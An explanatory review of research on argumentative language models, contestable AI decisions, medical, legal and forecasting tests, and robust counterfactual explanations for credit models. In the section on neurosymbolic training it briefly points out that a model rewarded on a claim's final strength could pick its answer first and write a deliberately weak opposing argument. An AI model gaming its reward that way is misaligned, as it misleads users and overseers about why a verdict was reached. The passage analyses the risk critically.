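| TruthfulClaim | Mixtral | 77 | 76 | 77 | 72 | 81 |
| TruthfulClaim | GPT-4o mini | 78 | 79 | 79 | 74 | 81 |
| StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini | 77 | 75 | 74 | 66 | 74 |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o mini | 74 | 72 | 71 | 62 | 71 |
| MedClaim | GPT-4o | 85 | 85 | 82 | 74 | 83 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought. This is fair for the version that starts from the model's confidence, which averaged about two percentage points below chain-of-thought across all 22 combinations of model and claims. Going to depth 2 made that version slightly worse.

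However, the arguments seem to have contributed very little. Across the same 22 combinations, adding them to the model's confidence raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points. When the verdict depended on the arguments alone, accuracy was about five points lower than with confidence alone.

A newer model did no better with a neutral start. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 2,186 questions about debates, such as which side won or whether a petitioner won a case in the US Supreme Court. ArgLLMs answered 66 per cent correctly at depth 1 and 65 per cent at depth 2, compared with 74 per cent when the model was asked directly. The test is hard for ArgLLMs because their arguments don't follow what each speaker said.

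Han and colleagues designed a method for this task, Qnt-Arg, which reached 78 per cent accuracy. It writes arguments from each speaker's point of view and scores an argument's quality separately from its relevance. It takes the claim's base score from a second model that specialises in choosing between given answers. That model scored 77 per cent by itself, and Qnt-Arg fell to 75 per cent with a neutral base score, so much of the accuracy again comes from the base score. The formal calculation also helped, since accuracy was only 75 per cent when a language model judged the claim from the same graph and scores instead.

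### Where the scores come from

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways to set an argument's base score. The simplest is to ask the model how good its own argument is and use the answer as the score. The other three, semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ, each have the model produce ten responses and measure how closely they agree in meaning, on the theory that responses vary more when a model is unsure.

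Simply asking the model was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 combinations of model, claims and settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ was the most accurate in 10. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the meanings of long, contentious arguments are difficult to compare, and that rescaling the results to between 0 and 1 added errors. They used fairly small models and ran each experiment only once.

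Their results for Gemma 2, a small Google model, show how little the argument scores can matter. These are the percentages of correct verdicts on TruthfulClaim at depth 1:

| Scoring method | Neutral start | Starting from the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a score | 68.2 | 73.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 51.6 | 74.6 |
| Eccentricity | 50.4 | 71.4 |
| LUQ | 56.0 | 71.4 |

Half the claims are true, so random guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. The semantic entropy scores were therefore almost useless by themselves, but the version that combined them with the model's confidence was the most accurate of all. A user looking at one of its graphs would see plausible arguments with precise scores and could not tell that the scores meant almost nothing.

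Other research also casts doubt on how well models judge arguments. Assessing argument quality was the hardest skill for models in *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 tasks involving arguments. In *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026), most models' ratings of the arguments on an issue correlated only weakly or moderately with their opinions on it, while the correlation was stronger in people.

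### Contesting a verdict

A user can contest an ArgLLM's answer by changing the graph, whereas telling a chatbot that it is wrong doesn't guarantee that its answer will change in the right direction. In the earlier example, a claim rises from 0.5 to 0.575 because it has a supporter at 0.85 and an attacker at 0.70, so the verdict is "true". If the user decides that the supporting argument relies on a poor source and cuts its score to 0.5, the attacker becomes stronger than the supporter by 0.2. The claim's strength falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40, and the verdict becomes "false".

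Freedman and colleagues give a real example from StrategyClaim in which the system wrongly labelled a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. The argument contained a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

They define two properties that make this kind of correction reliable. An argument counts in favour of the claim if there is an even number of attacks on the path from it to the claim, and against the claim if the number is odd. An attacker's attacker, for example, counts in favour. The properties are:

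- **Base score contestability.** Raising the base score of an argument in favour never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of an argument against never raises it.
- **Argument relation contestability.** Adding an argument in favour never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding an argument against never raises it.

DF-QuAD has both properties. Raising an argument's base score can't lower its strength. A stronger supporter can't weaken the argument it supports, and a stronger attacker can't strengthen the argument it attacks. The effect therefore reverses at each attack on the way to the claim, and an even number of reversals cancels out. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its score from 0, because an argument with a strength of 0 makes no difference. The proof requires every argument to have only one path to the claim, which is always the case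 in an ArgLLM's graph.

These properties rule out movement in the wrong direction, but they don't guarantee a different verdict. In the Kepler example, the supporter and attacker also have scores of 0.85 and 0.70, but the claim's final strength is 0.75, so it must have started at about 0.71. Cutting the supporter to 0.5 would lower the claim only to about 0.56, which still gives a verdict of "true". The user would have to cut the supporter to about 0.4 to change the verdict.

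Under DF-QuAD, a correction sometimes has no effect, because an attacker at full strength makes the other attackers irrelevant. The quadratic energy rule satisfies stricter versions of both properties, which guarantee some change in strength unless strengths have already reached 0 or 1. Freedman and colleagues found it only slightly less accurate than DF-QuAD, so it may be the better choice where contestability matters most.

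*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a web application in which anyone can try this. The app draws the graph, with a slider for each argument's base score and buttons for adding supporters and attackers. Users can also make objections in a chat window or upload PDF documents for the model to draw on. The app handles one yes-or-no question and one user at a time, and works only with OpenAI's models. Dejl and colleagues limit graphs to depth 2 to avoid overloading people, but they allow up to four supporters and four attackers for each argument. The largest possible graph therefore has 73 arguments, surely too many for most people to check.

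A user's correction applies only to the current graph, so the model may make the same mistake about the next claim. ArgEval, the system in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026), lets people contest general rules instead.

### Finding what to change

In a large graph, a user may not know which score to dispute. Even in the three-argument example, she could turn 0.575 into a "false" verdict by cutting the supporter from 0.85 to 0.70, raising the attacker from 0.70 to 0.85, or lowering the claim's base score from 0.5 to 0.41.

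Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, search for changes to base scores that would put certain arguments in a desired order, such as "approve the loan" above "refuse it". The user can specify which scores may change, and the ideal answer is the one with the smallest total change. Sometimes no answer exists, for example if none of those scores affects the arguments in question.

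Their program changes each score very slightly to see whether the order gets closer to the desired one, then adjusts all the scores accordingly and repeats. On random graphs with several layers, it almost always succeeded when it could change every score. But that version of the problem is easy to solve by giving the final arguments scores in the desired order and setting all the others to 0. When the program could change only some scores, it sometimes failed, and a failure doesn't show whether a solution exists.

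A user may also accept an argument but think the system gives it too much importance. Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, give every attack and support a weight between 0 and 1, and look for weights that produce a desired final strength. They prove that the possible strengths form a continuous range, and show how to calculate its ends. In tests on random graphs with 10 to 100 arguments, their program always reached the target, usually in a fraction of a second. The target was always the middle of the range, so these tests don't show how well the program works near the ends.

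The main example, a film recommender, shows why the range matters. A film scores 0.827, and a user thinks it should score 0.3. The arguments about acting, themes and writing affect the score so little that, by my calculation from the published figures, no choice of weights could bring it below about 0.77. To bring it down to 0.3, the user would have to dispute the film's own base score.

Both methods help find the parts of a graph that matter most. But neither can determine whether the user has good grounds for a change, so they would work just as well for someone who only wants a different answer.

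### Is the graph a faithful explanation?

The main objection to ArgLLMs is that the arguments and scores still come from an opaque model. If the model has learned a bias from its training data, it might write a persuasive argument for one side and a weak one for the other. The graph would show exactly how those two arguments led to the verdict, but not why one was so much stronger than the other.

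Freedman and colleagues make the narrower claim that an ArgLLM's explanation is faithful because its verdict depends only on the arguments, their scores and DF-QuAD. They compare the graph to a decision tree, whose rules explain its decisions because the program only follows those rules. Chain-of-thought doesn't guarantee this, because a model can reach its answer by different reasoning from what it writes. Freedman and colleagues argue that people would also disagree about how strong an argument is, so the best test of the scores is whether they lead to accurate verdicts.

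The narrower claim is correct, and it is enough for contestability, since a user can refute a bad argument without knowing why the model wrote it. It is much less reassuring as an explanation, because the version of ArgLLMs that competes with chain-of-thought gets most of its accuracy from the model's confidence in the claim, a number given without reasons. The results with semantic entropy also show that accurate verdicts are weak evidence that the argument scores are reliable.

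*Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, a newer paper from Toni's group, removes the unexplained number by always starting the claim at 0.5. It trains the models that write and score the arguments, using DF-QuAD to evaluate the resulting verdicts. The training also encourages the scoring model to give similar scores to different wordings of the same argument, which should make the scores more meaningful. The method allows a verdict of "uncertain". On two sets of claims, it beat earlier argumentative methods and was competitive with asking models directly.

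However, the reward for the model that writes the arguments depends on the claim's final strength. A model could therefore earn the full reward by choosing an answer first and then writing a weak argument for the other side. The verdict would still follow from the graph, but the model would have decided it before writing the arguments.

In the position paper *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, including Toni (2026), accept that the reasoning inside language models is largely opaque. They propose separating the writing of arguments from their evaluation, and linking every argument to the passage it came from so that people can check it. In one example, a system recommends a drug, a doctor adds that the patient has a condition that makes it unsafe, and the system recalculates and may advise against it. The doctor can correct the recommendation because she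 has information the system lacks. A user with less information than the model may not notice that an argument is false or missing. Vasileiou and colleagues list as open questions how easily people can find and correct mistakes, and whether checking the arguments takes longer than doing the work without the system.

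## Contesting general rules, and tests in medicine, law and forecasting

A correction to an ArgLLM's graph doesn't carry over to the next case. If a doctor stops the system from recommending surgery for a man whose tumour is too deep in the brain to remove safely, it may still recommend surgery for the next patient with the same kind of tumour.

Dejl, Williams and Toni designed ArgEval to avoid this. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (March 2026), they have the model write the arguments once and reuse them for every patient.

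### How ArgEval works

1. A language model reads the relevant guidelines and lists the available options, such as treatments for a disease.
2. For each option, it writes a general graph of arguments for and against. Each argument has a base score and a condition that determines when it applies. For example, one argument against surgery applies only if the tumour involves a critical area of the brain or the patient scores below 50 on a standard scale of fitness.
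3. For each patient, the model extracts details such as age and fitness from a written description. An ordinary program then removes every argument whose condition isn't met, along with any arguments attached to it.
4. DF-QuAD computes the option's final strength from the arguments that are left.

Suppose surgery starts with a score of 0.5. A supporting argument scored 0.8 applies to every patient, and an attacking argument scored 0.7 applies only to frail patients. For a fit patient, the program removes the attacking argument, and surgery scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. For a frail patient, both arguments remain, and surgery scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. A doctor who thinks 0.55 is too high can raise the attacking argument's score to 0.9. Surgery then scores 0.45 for this and every later frail patient, and still scores 0.9 for fit patients.

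Dejl, Williams and Toni call a method globally contestable if a correction prompted by one case can improve the results for others. A bad correction can also affect other cases, and a correction that suits one frail patient may be wrong for another who needs surgery. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) warn that people may supply misleading evidence, deliberately or not, and suggest restricting who can contribute.

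### The glioblastoma test

The ArgEval team tested the system on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model found 179 treatments in four clinical guidelines, and the team kept the nine single treatments that at least three of the guidelines mentioned.

The team invented the patients by combining values of five characteristics. An oncologist chose four that affect treatment, namely age, fitness, the tumour's location and the state of a gene called MGMT, and the team added sex, which shouldn't affect it. This gave 360 combinations, and a language model wrote a short description of each. The team then used a set of rules, which the oncologist reviewed, to label each treatment for each patient as "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", making 3,240 labels.

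A score matches "recommended" if it is between 0.5 and 1, "maybe recommended" if between 0.25 and 0.75, and "not recommended" if between 0 and 0.5. This is generous because the ranges overlap. A score of 0.45 matches two labels, and a score of exactly 0.5 matches all three if the ends of the ranges count.

The table compares ArgEval with asking the model directly and with a version of ArgLLMs that builds a new graph for each patient and treatment. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes:

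| Model | Method | Labels matched | Tokens written (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Asking directly | 86.3% | 5.4 |
| | ArgLLMs, best variant | 86.2% | 21.7 |
| | ArgEval, best variant | 88.2% | 1.4 |
| | ArgEval, weakest variant | 62.8% | 1.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Asking directly | 87.8% | 6.6 |
| | ArgLLMs, best variant | 86.8% | 19.9 |
| | ArgEval, best variant | 84.9% | 1.9 |
| | ArgEval, weakest variant | 44.3% | 0.7 |

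The method does use fewer tokens, because once the graphs exist the model only has to extract details from each description. The gain in accuracy is much less certain. The 88.2 per cent comes from the best of eight variants, and with gpt-oss-20b, asking the model directly was more accurate than all eight. The settings that reached 88.2 per cent with one model reached only 70.1 per cent with the other, so a hospital would need its own labelled cases to choose the settings.

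In the weakest variants, the model gave each treatment its own starting score instead of 0.5, which reduced the number of matches in all eight comparisons. ArgLLMs did better on factual claims when they started from the model's confidence, but in that case the model had read the claim before scoring it. ArgEval's model scores a treatment before it receives any patient's details, and a treatment that is good in general may be wrong for a particular patient.

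### Correcting one case

The team then took a variant with middling results, which had matched 80.1 per cent of the labels, and corrected its mistakes about one patient. The variant had correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it had ranked two unsuitable treatments, a longer course and surgery, above a chemotherapy drug that might have helped.

The graph for the longer course already contained the right objection, that the short course is usually better for elderly patients, but four supporting arguments outweighed it, so the team slightly raised the scores of attacking arguments and lowered those of supporting ones. The graph for surgery also contained the right objections, but the model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus, which is deep in the brain. The team therefore clarified the descriptions of two of the details the model had to extract.

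These changes raised the matches across all patients to 87.8 per cent, a gain of about 250 labels. This was the best result for any method with gpt-oss-20b, but only about three labels better than asking the model directly.

Corrections would probably spread less well in a real hospital. A third of the invented patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so one clarification could help with 120 of them. The labels also came from fixed rules about a few characteristics, which suits a system that stores general rules. Real patients differ in many more ways, and their doctors may disagree. ArgEval's designers also made the corrections themselves and knew the right answers. They leave the question of whether doctors could do the same to future studies.

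### Legal questions

Lindsay, Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Argumentative LLMs for Legal Information Entailment*, tested ArgLLMs on questions from the 2025 round of COLIEE, an annual competition in processing legal texts, and asked experts to look at the arguments. In one task, which *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025) describes, a system reads articles of the Japanese Civil Code and answers yes or no to a legal question. For example, given an article that lets minors cancel contracts they made without a parent's consent, the system might have to answer whether it follows that a minor whose mother consented can cancel.

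ArgLLMs were about as accurate as chain-of-thought prompting, and more accurate than over half of the official entries. The winning team used a simpler method that, according to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026), mainly relied on showing a Japanese language model a few solved examples.

Legal experts reviewed 20 of the explanations. In 17, they found the arguments on the correct side both sound and faithful to the legal context, meaning true to the law, though not necessarily to the model's own reasoning. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent. The figure also leaves out the arguments on the wrong side. A lawyer using the system wouldn't know in advance which side was correct, so it matters just as much whether she could tell that the wrong side's arguments were weak.

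### Coherent forecasts

To correct an argument graph, people need some sense of the conclusion its arguments lead to. In *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) studied this with predictions about future events. They call a forecaster coherent if her prediction agrees with her views on the arguments.

In the forecasting system ArguCast, people vote on arguments for and against an event. An argument gets a base score of 0.5 if a person accepts it and 0 if she is unsure. If she rejects it, it also gets 0.5 but counts for the opposite side. DF-QuAD then computes the strength of the event, usually from a neutral start. Her prediction must be above a chosen threshold, such as 50 per cent, if the strength is above 0.5, and below the threshold if the strength is below 0.5.

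Suppose a forecaster rejects the only argument that a tennis player will win and accepts the only argument that she will lose. The claim "she will win" then has two attackers, each with a strength of 0.5. Their combined strength is 0.75, so the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.125. If the forecaster predicts an 85 per cent chance that she will win, he is incoherent.

The team applied the rule to language models, using 595 questions from a public forecasting site. Many questions had several possible answers, and the team turned them into 2,923 separate statements. Each model made a prediction about every statement, and an ArgLLM wrote and scored one argument on each side. The team then discarded the incoherent predictions:

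| Model | Accuracy on all statements | Predictions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 77% | 55% | 80% |
| Mixtral | 75% | 58% | 78% |
| Llama 3 | 75% | 44% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 59% | 80% |

The filter seems to pick out more reliable predictions, but it doesn't improve any of them. It leaves around half the statements unanswered, and those may be the harder ones. The accuracy figures are also less impressive than they look, because if each question has one right answer, a forecaster who said "no" to every statement would be right about 80 per cent of the time.

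Gorur and colleagues also tried the filter on 169 visitors to a London festival in June 2024, who predicted events such as whether England would win the Euro 2024 football tournament. When the threshold was the forecast from a betting exchange or the forecasting site Metaculus, filtering moved the visitors' average closer to that forecast on all three questions. But that forecast was also the measure of success, and on two of the questions only six people passed the filter. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the average for England moved slightly further from the forecast.

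Finally, the team tested whether people judge predictions by the same rule. They recruited 100 people online and kept the 46 who passed every attention check. Each saw four debates with the votes and prediction of an invented forecaster called Alex, and said whether they agreed with the prediction. Their answers matched the rule in only 96 of 184 cases. They accepted 44 of the 56 coherent predictions, but also 76 of the 128 incoherent ones. Their answers matched somewhat more often in more complicated debates, which the team had not expected.

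Gorur and colleagues conclude that forecasting systems should enforce the rule, since people don't follow it naturally. But the rule may be too crude. It gives equal weight to every argument a person accepts, so someone who accepts one decisive reason to expect an event and two trivial reasons to doubt it has to predict that the event is unlikely. Either way, this is a problem for contestability, because people who disagree with a system about what follows from a set of arguments may object to the wrong argument.

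### Doctors, charts and text

Other researchers at Imperial have measured how AI advice affects doctors' decisions, though without argument graphs. Kostopoulou, Arora and Pálfi (2022), in *Using cancer risk algorithms to improve risk estimates and referral decisions*, described 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer to 157 British GPs. The GPs said how inclined they were to refer each patient to a specialist, then saw an algorithm's estimate of the patient's cancer risk and could change their answers. They changed their inclination 26 per cent of the time and switched their decision 3 per cent of the time. Their decisions became more consistent with clinical guidelines.

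In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), GPs on average gave the algorithm as much weight as their own judgement. However, *Ethical and legal implications of implementing risk algorithms for early detection* notes that these 157 GPs were reluctant to withhold a referral when the algorithm's risk estimate was low.

In a follow-up study, adding a chart to explain how much each symptom and risk factor counted made GPs no more likely to trust the algorithm or take its advice. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024) therefore compared different explanations of QCancer, an algorithm that estimates cancer risk, by testing 94 members of the public and 69 medical students.

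One method, Occlusion-1, resets one feature at a time to a healthy value and records how much the risk changes. For an invented 65-year-old smoker with a 31.9 per cent risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet, removing her difficulty swallowing would lower the risk by 30.8 percentage points, and changing her age to 40 would lower it by 28.7. The effects overlap, so they can't be added together. The other method, SHAP, averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the others. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation, from 0 to 10:

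| Group | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.6 | 5.5 | 6.6 |
| Medical students | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

Among the public, the format mattered more than the method, since Occlusion-1 did better than SHAP only when it was in words. The students rated the two Occlusion-1 formats about equally. The public also trusted the Occlusion-1 text more than the SHAP chart, while the students' only clear preference on trust was for the Occlusion-1 chart over the SHAP chart. Rago and colleagues did not test SHAP in words because they couldn't find a wording that was both accurate and easy to follow.

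People's ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to what they understood. Most could name the feature that mattered most, but when Rago and colleagues asked them to choose the correct description of the percentages from four options, only the students given Occlusion-1 reliably did better than guessing, and even they were usually wrong. Argument graphs are mostly in words, which may make them easier to follow than charts, but users could easily misread their scores too, for example by mistaking a final strength of 0.575 for a 57.5 per cent probability.

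### Do people make better decisions?

The study of 157 GPs comes closest to showing that people decide better with help from an algorithm. But the GPs saw a risk score rather than an argument graph, and the study measured whether they followed guidelines, not whether they found more cancers. None of the studies of ArgEval, legal questions or forecasting compares people's decisions with and without an argument graph. Vasileiou and colleagues consider it an open question whether people and AI systems that argue together make fewer errors than either would alone, and note that ordinary accuracy scores may not show this.

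A graph might also help more if it came without a recommendation. Yin and colleagues cite evidence that people who see a recommendation with an explanation tend to rely on it too much or dismiss it without much thought. They propose showing the evidence for and against several options instead, and ArgEval's graphs for nine treatments could be presented this way. Their position paper includes no experiment. To test either approach, researchers would have to include cases where the system is wrong and see whether doctors with the graph catch more mistakes than doctors without it.

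## Counterfactual explanations with guarantees

A counterfactual explanation tells a person what change in their circumstances would have led to a different decision, such as "you would have got the mortgage with £3,000 more in savings". It leaves the system as it is, whereas contesting an argument graph changes the system's reasoning. Toni's group has worked on ensuring that such advice still holds when the person has followed it. Its main method treats this as a verification problem and solves it with integer programming, as Lomuscio and Maganti did for neural networks.

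Researchers usually define a counterfactual explanation as the nearest input that gets a different decision. If a classifier rejects x, the explanation is

the x′ closest to x that the classifier accepts.

The usual distance measure scales each feature to run from 0 to 1, then adds up the sizes of the changes. This favours counterfactuals that change only a few features.

### Why advice goes out of date

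Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula 2x − 3, where x measures their savings, and accepts anyone who scores at least 0. An applicant with x = 1 scores −1. The bank advises her to raise x to 1.5, the nearest accepted value, which scores exactly 0. While she saves, the bank retrains its model on new data, and the formula becomes 1.95x − 3.05. At x = 1.5 she now scores −0.125, and the bank rejects her again.

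The nearest accepted input always has this weakness, because it lies on the boundary between acceptance and rejection. In slides for a seminar at Imperial, Leofante (2023) describes the bank's choice between honouring its old advice, which the new data may contradict, and withdrawing it, which would upset the applicant.

### Networks with interval weights

In *Formalising the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks*, Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2022) accept a counterfactual only if it works for every network that could result from changing each weight and bias by up to some amount δ.

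If δ is 0.1, the bank's weight can be from 1.9 to 2.1, and its constant from −3.1 to −2.9. For a positive x, the lowest possible score is 1.9x − 3.1. At x = 1.5 this is −0.25, so the original advice can fail. To be sure of approval, the applicant needs an x of at least 3.1/1.9, or about 1.63. She has to raise x by 0.63 instead of 0.5, which is about a quarter more.

A neural network has too many weights to do this calculation by hand, so the team replaces each weight with an interval and uses a solver to find the lowest possible score. The program uses the same on/off switches as Lomuscio and Maganti's, but each unit's sum now has a range. If an earlier unit outputs 4 and the weight is between 1.9 and 2.1, that unit contributes between 7.6 and 8.4 to the sum. The constraint h ≥ s becomes h ≥ lowest sum, and h ≤ s + M × d becomes h ≤ highest sum + M × d. These constraints stay linear because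 neither ReLU outputs nor inputs scaled to between 0 and 1 can be negative.

If the lowest score is at least 0, this proves that the counterfactual holds for all of the infinitely many networks within the intervals. Like SafeAdapt's proof, it covers a range of weights for a fixed input.

The 2022 method uses an existing program to generate more and more distant counterfactuals until one passes the solver's check, but it can stop too early. *Interval Abstractions for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues, 2024) adds a method called RNCE, which searches the training data for the nearest past case that passes and always finds it if one exists.

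### Validity after retraining

The 2024 experiments used small networks, with two hidden layers of 6 to 20 units. The team retrained each network 15 times, in some cases from scratch with new data, and checked how much of the advice still worked. The table compares the nearest counterfactuals with ones certified for a smaller and a larger δ. Distances are multiples of the distance to the nearest counterfactual:

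| Data | Nearest: still valid | Smaller δ: still valid | Smaller δ: distance | Larger δ: still valid | Larger δ: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 48.5% | 100% | 2.3 | 100% | 5.7 |
| COMPAS | 25.6% | 99.8% | 1.8 | 100% | 5.1 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 63.3% | 100% | 1.4 | 100% | 2.0 |
| Home equity loans | 22.0% | 100% | 2.2 | 100% | 3.5 |

The improvement is large, but people may have to change about twice as much for the smaller δ, and up to nearly six times as much for the larger one. Advice from ROAR, an earlier method designed for robustness, almost always remained valid after retraining, but the changes it required were between 9 and 42 times as large as those in the advice certified for the smaller δ.

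Only part of this success is proved, because the certificate covers weight changes up to δ and training a network from scratch can change its weights by much more. The team chose the smaller δ by trial, as the lowest value for which all the counterfactuals in a separate set of cases remained valid. This value matched the weight changes from updating a network with only about 2 per cent of the new data. On COMPAS, 0.2 per cent of the checks after retraining failed, even though the solver had certified every counterfactual for this δ. The 100 per cent figures are therefore good experimental results, but a bank that wanted a guarantee would have to keep the weight changes from its updates within δ.

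Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object to measuring a network's change by its weights, because the weights can change greatly while the predictions hardly change. For example, swapping two hidden units, together with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs. Under a bound on the weights, the swapped network would count as very different. The worst combination of small changes may also never occur in real retraining, so the certificate can require more of applicants than necessary. A less strict test could estimate the share of possible networks for which the advice works, but *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) proves that calculating this share exactly is also computationally hard.

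A certified counterfactual may also describe an unlikely person. The team measured this with an outlier score, where a value near 1 means a profile resembles real ones. On the home equity data, the score rose from 1.4 for the nearest counterfactuals to 3.0 for those certified for the larger δ. RNCE's counterfactuals scored 1.1, but they required about three times as much change as those from the other certified method. In its basic form, RNCE also gives the applicant a copy of someone else's record, which could be a privacy problem.

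### When the applicant misses the target

People rarely follow advice exactly. If the applicant aims for 1.5 and reaches 1.45, she scores −0.1 and the bank rejects her even though its formula hasn't changed. The bank would have to advise 1.6 to allow for a miss of 0.1, and about 1.73 to allow for the weight changes above as well.

This is a question of local robustness around the counterfactual. Leofante and Lomuscio, who come from different traditions, worked on it together in *Towards Robust Contrastive Explanations for Human-Neural Multi-Agent Systems* (2023), using Venus and VeriNet to check advice for a credit-scoring network. They first checked counterfactuals from CEM, a popular method. These tolerated small misses, but most failed when the misses were larger. The researchers then used a verifier to find their own counterfactuals, and repeated the check with different margins to find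 the largest miss each could tolerate.

Those margins were also small on average, but the applicant or a regulator can see them and discard advice that is too fragile. The method can rule out advice that nobody could follow, for example by allowing changes to education but not to ethnicity.

### When equally accurate models disagree

Even without retraining, a bank might have several models that are equally accurate but make different decisions. In *Counterfactual Explanations and Model Multiplicity*, Leofante, Botoeva and Rajani (2023) trained five networks on the same German credit data, changing only the random starting point. Only 19.6 per cent of the counterfactuals from one standard method worked on all five networks.

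To find a counterfactual that works for several networks, one method puts them all into one integer program with a shared input and requires every network to change its decision. The solver found a counterfactual in every case, taking about 12 seconds for 50 small networks. Each counterfactual is proven to work for the networks in the program, but not for any others.

The extra distance varied a lot between datasets, though Leofante and colleagues describe it as slight. Compared with a standard method's advice for a single network, the advice for five networks was slightly closer on the credit data, 42 per cent further away on diabetes data, and nearly three times as far away on air pollution data. The last comparison is rough because it seems to cover different inputs.

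The joint program applies only when all the models initially reject the applicant. *Recourse under Model Multiplicity via Argumentative Ensembling (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Rago and colleagues, 2023) covers models that make different decisions about her. Its method, argumentative ensembling, finds a counterfactual for each model and builds a graph in which all the models and counterfactuals are arguments. A model and its own counterfactual support each other. Models that make different decisions attack each other, and so do a model and a counterfactual that doesn't change its decision. The method then looks for arguments that can be accepted together, as in Dung's frameworks.

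Suppose models A, B and C reject the applicant and D accepts her. The advice from A and from B works on both of them but not on C, and C's advice works only on C. A majority vote would reject her, and the bank might then give her C's advice, which would fail on two of the three models that rejected her. A and B form the largest group of models that agree on the decision and whose advice works on every model in the group, so the bank rejects her and gives her advice that works on both. The bank can also rank the models, for example by accuracy, so that the better ones take priority.

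This guarantee needs no solver, because the program can test each piece of advice on each model. But it covers only the models in the chosen set, so the applicant could still fail if the bank later switched to C. An extended version, *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025), analyses four rules for choosing the set.

### LAPACE

All these methods give the applicant one target for each model or group of models. LAPACE (Latent Path Counterfactual Explanations), which Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025) present in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, gives her a choice of several paths:

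1. **Learn typical profiles.** A second neural network learns to compress each person's record into a short list of numbers and to rebuild the record from it. It also sorts the compressed records into clusters, with separate clusters for people the classifier accepts and people it rejects. The centre of each "accepted" cluster, once rebuilt, is a typical successful applicant.
2. **Draw the paths.** LAPACE compresses the applicant's own record and draws a straight line from it to the centre of each "accepted" cluster.
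3. **Rebuild the points.** It turns points along each line back into full records. The early ones are close to the applicant, and the later ones ask for more change but are more likely to survive retraining.

One path might lead to a typical applicant with high savings, and another to one with a long employment history. The applicant can choose which path to follow and how far. The bank doesn't have to reveal the classifier's weights, because LAPACE needs only its decisions. The profiles are synthetic, so they don't expose anyone's record.

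Jiang and colleagues say that LAPACE guarantees stability, meaning that similar applicants get similar advice. This is certain for the endpoints of the paths, because everyone who wants the same decision gets the same set of typical profiles, but the earlier points depend on where the applicant starts. Jiang and colleagues do not prove that the advice will stay valid after retraining, whereas the interval method guarantees this for changes up to δ. They expect typical profiles to be safer because these lie well inside the accepted group, and they test this by experiment.

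### Using a counterfactual to dispute a decision

A better margin helps an applicant who accepts the decision and wants to succeed next time. It may not help one who thinks the decision was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call the first aim recourse and the second contestability, which for them means having information that can serve as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They argue that the usual counterfactuals suit recourse much better, and consider three kinds of mistake:

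- **Discrimination.** "You would have got an interview if you were white" is strong evidence of discrimination. But it is useless as advice, so a program that looks for changes people can make will leave it out.
- **A pattern that doesn't apply.** A model predicts that a vegan will suffer from chronic fatigue, because vegan diets are often low in iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause too much iron. "The prediction would be different if you weren't vegan" could help him show the mistake, but only if he knows enough medicine to see why.
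- **Wrong data.** A bank rejects a woman because its records overstate her debts. "You would be approved with a debt-to-income ratio below this figure" would reveal the error if she knows that her ratio is already lower. But the bank might give her a counterfactual about something else, and it would be simpler to show her the record.

In all three cases, some counterfactual would help people dispute the decision, but the right one is hard to get. The bank has little reason to look for it and may prefer to give one that hides its mistake. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker. Without a limit, someone could use the questions to copy the model or infer private data.

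The Imperial methods support the distinction. Suppose the applicant's savings are really 1.55, but the bank has recorded them as 1. The nearest counterfactual, 1.5, would show her that something is wrong, because she already has more than that. The robust counterfactual, 1.63, adds a margin that makes the advice safer, but it exceeds her real savings, so it would hide the error and she might just save more. Leofante and Lomuscio's option to keep ethnicity fixed is equally sensible for recourse, but it excludes the counterfactual that would reveal discrimination.

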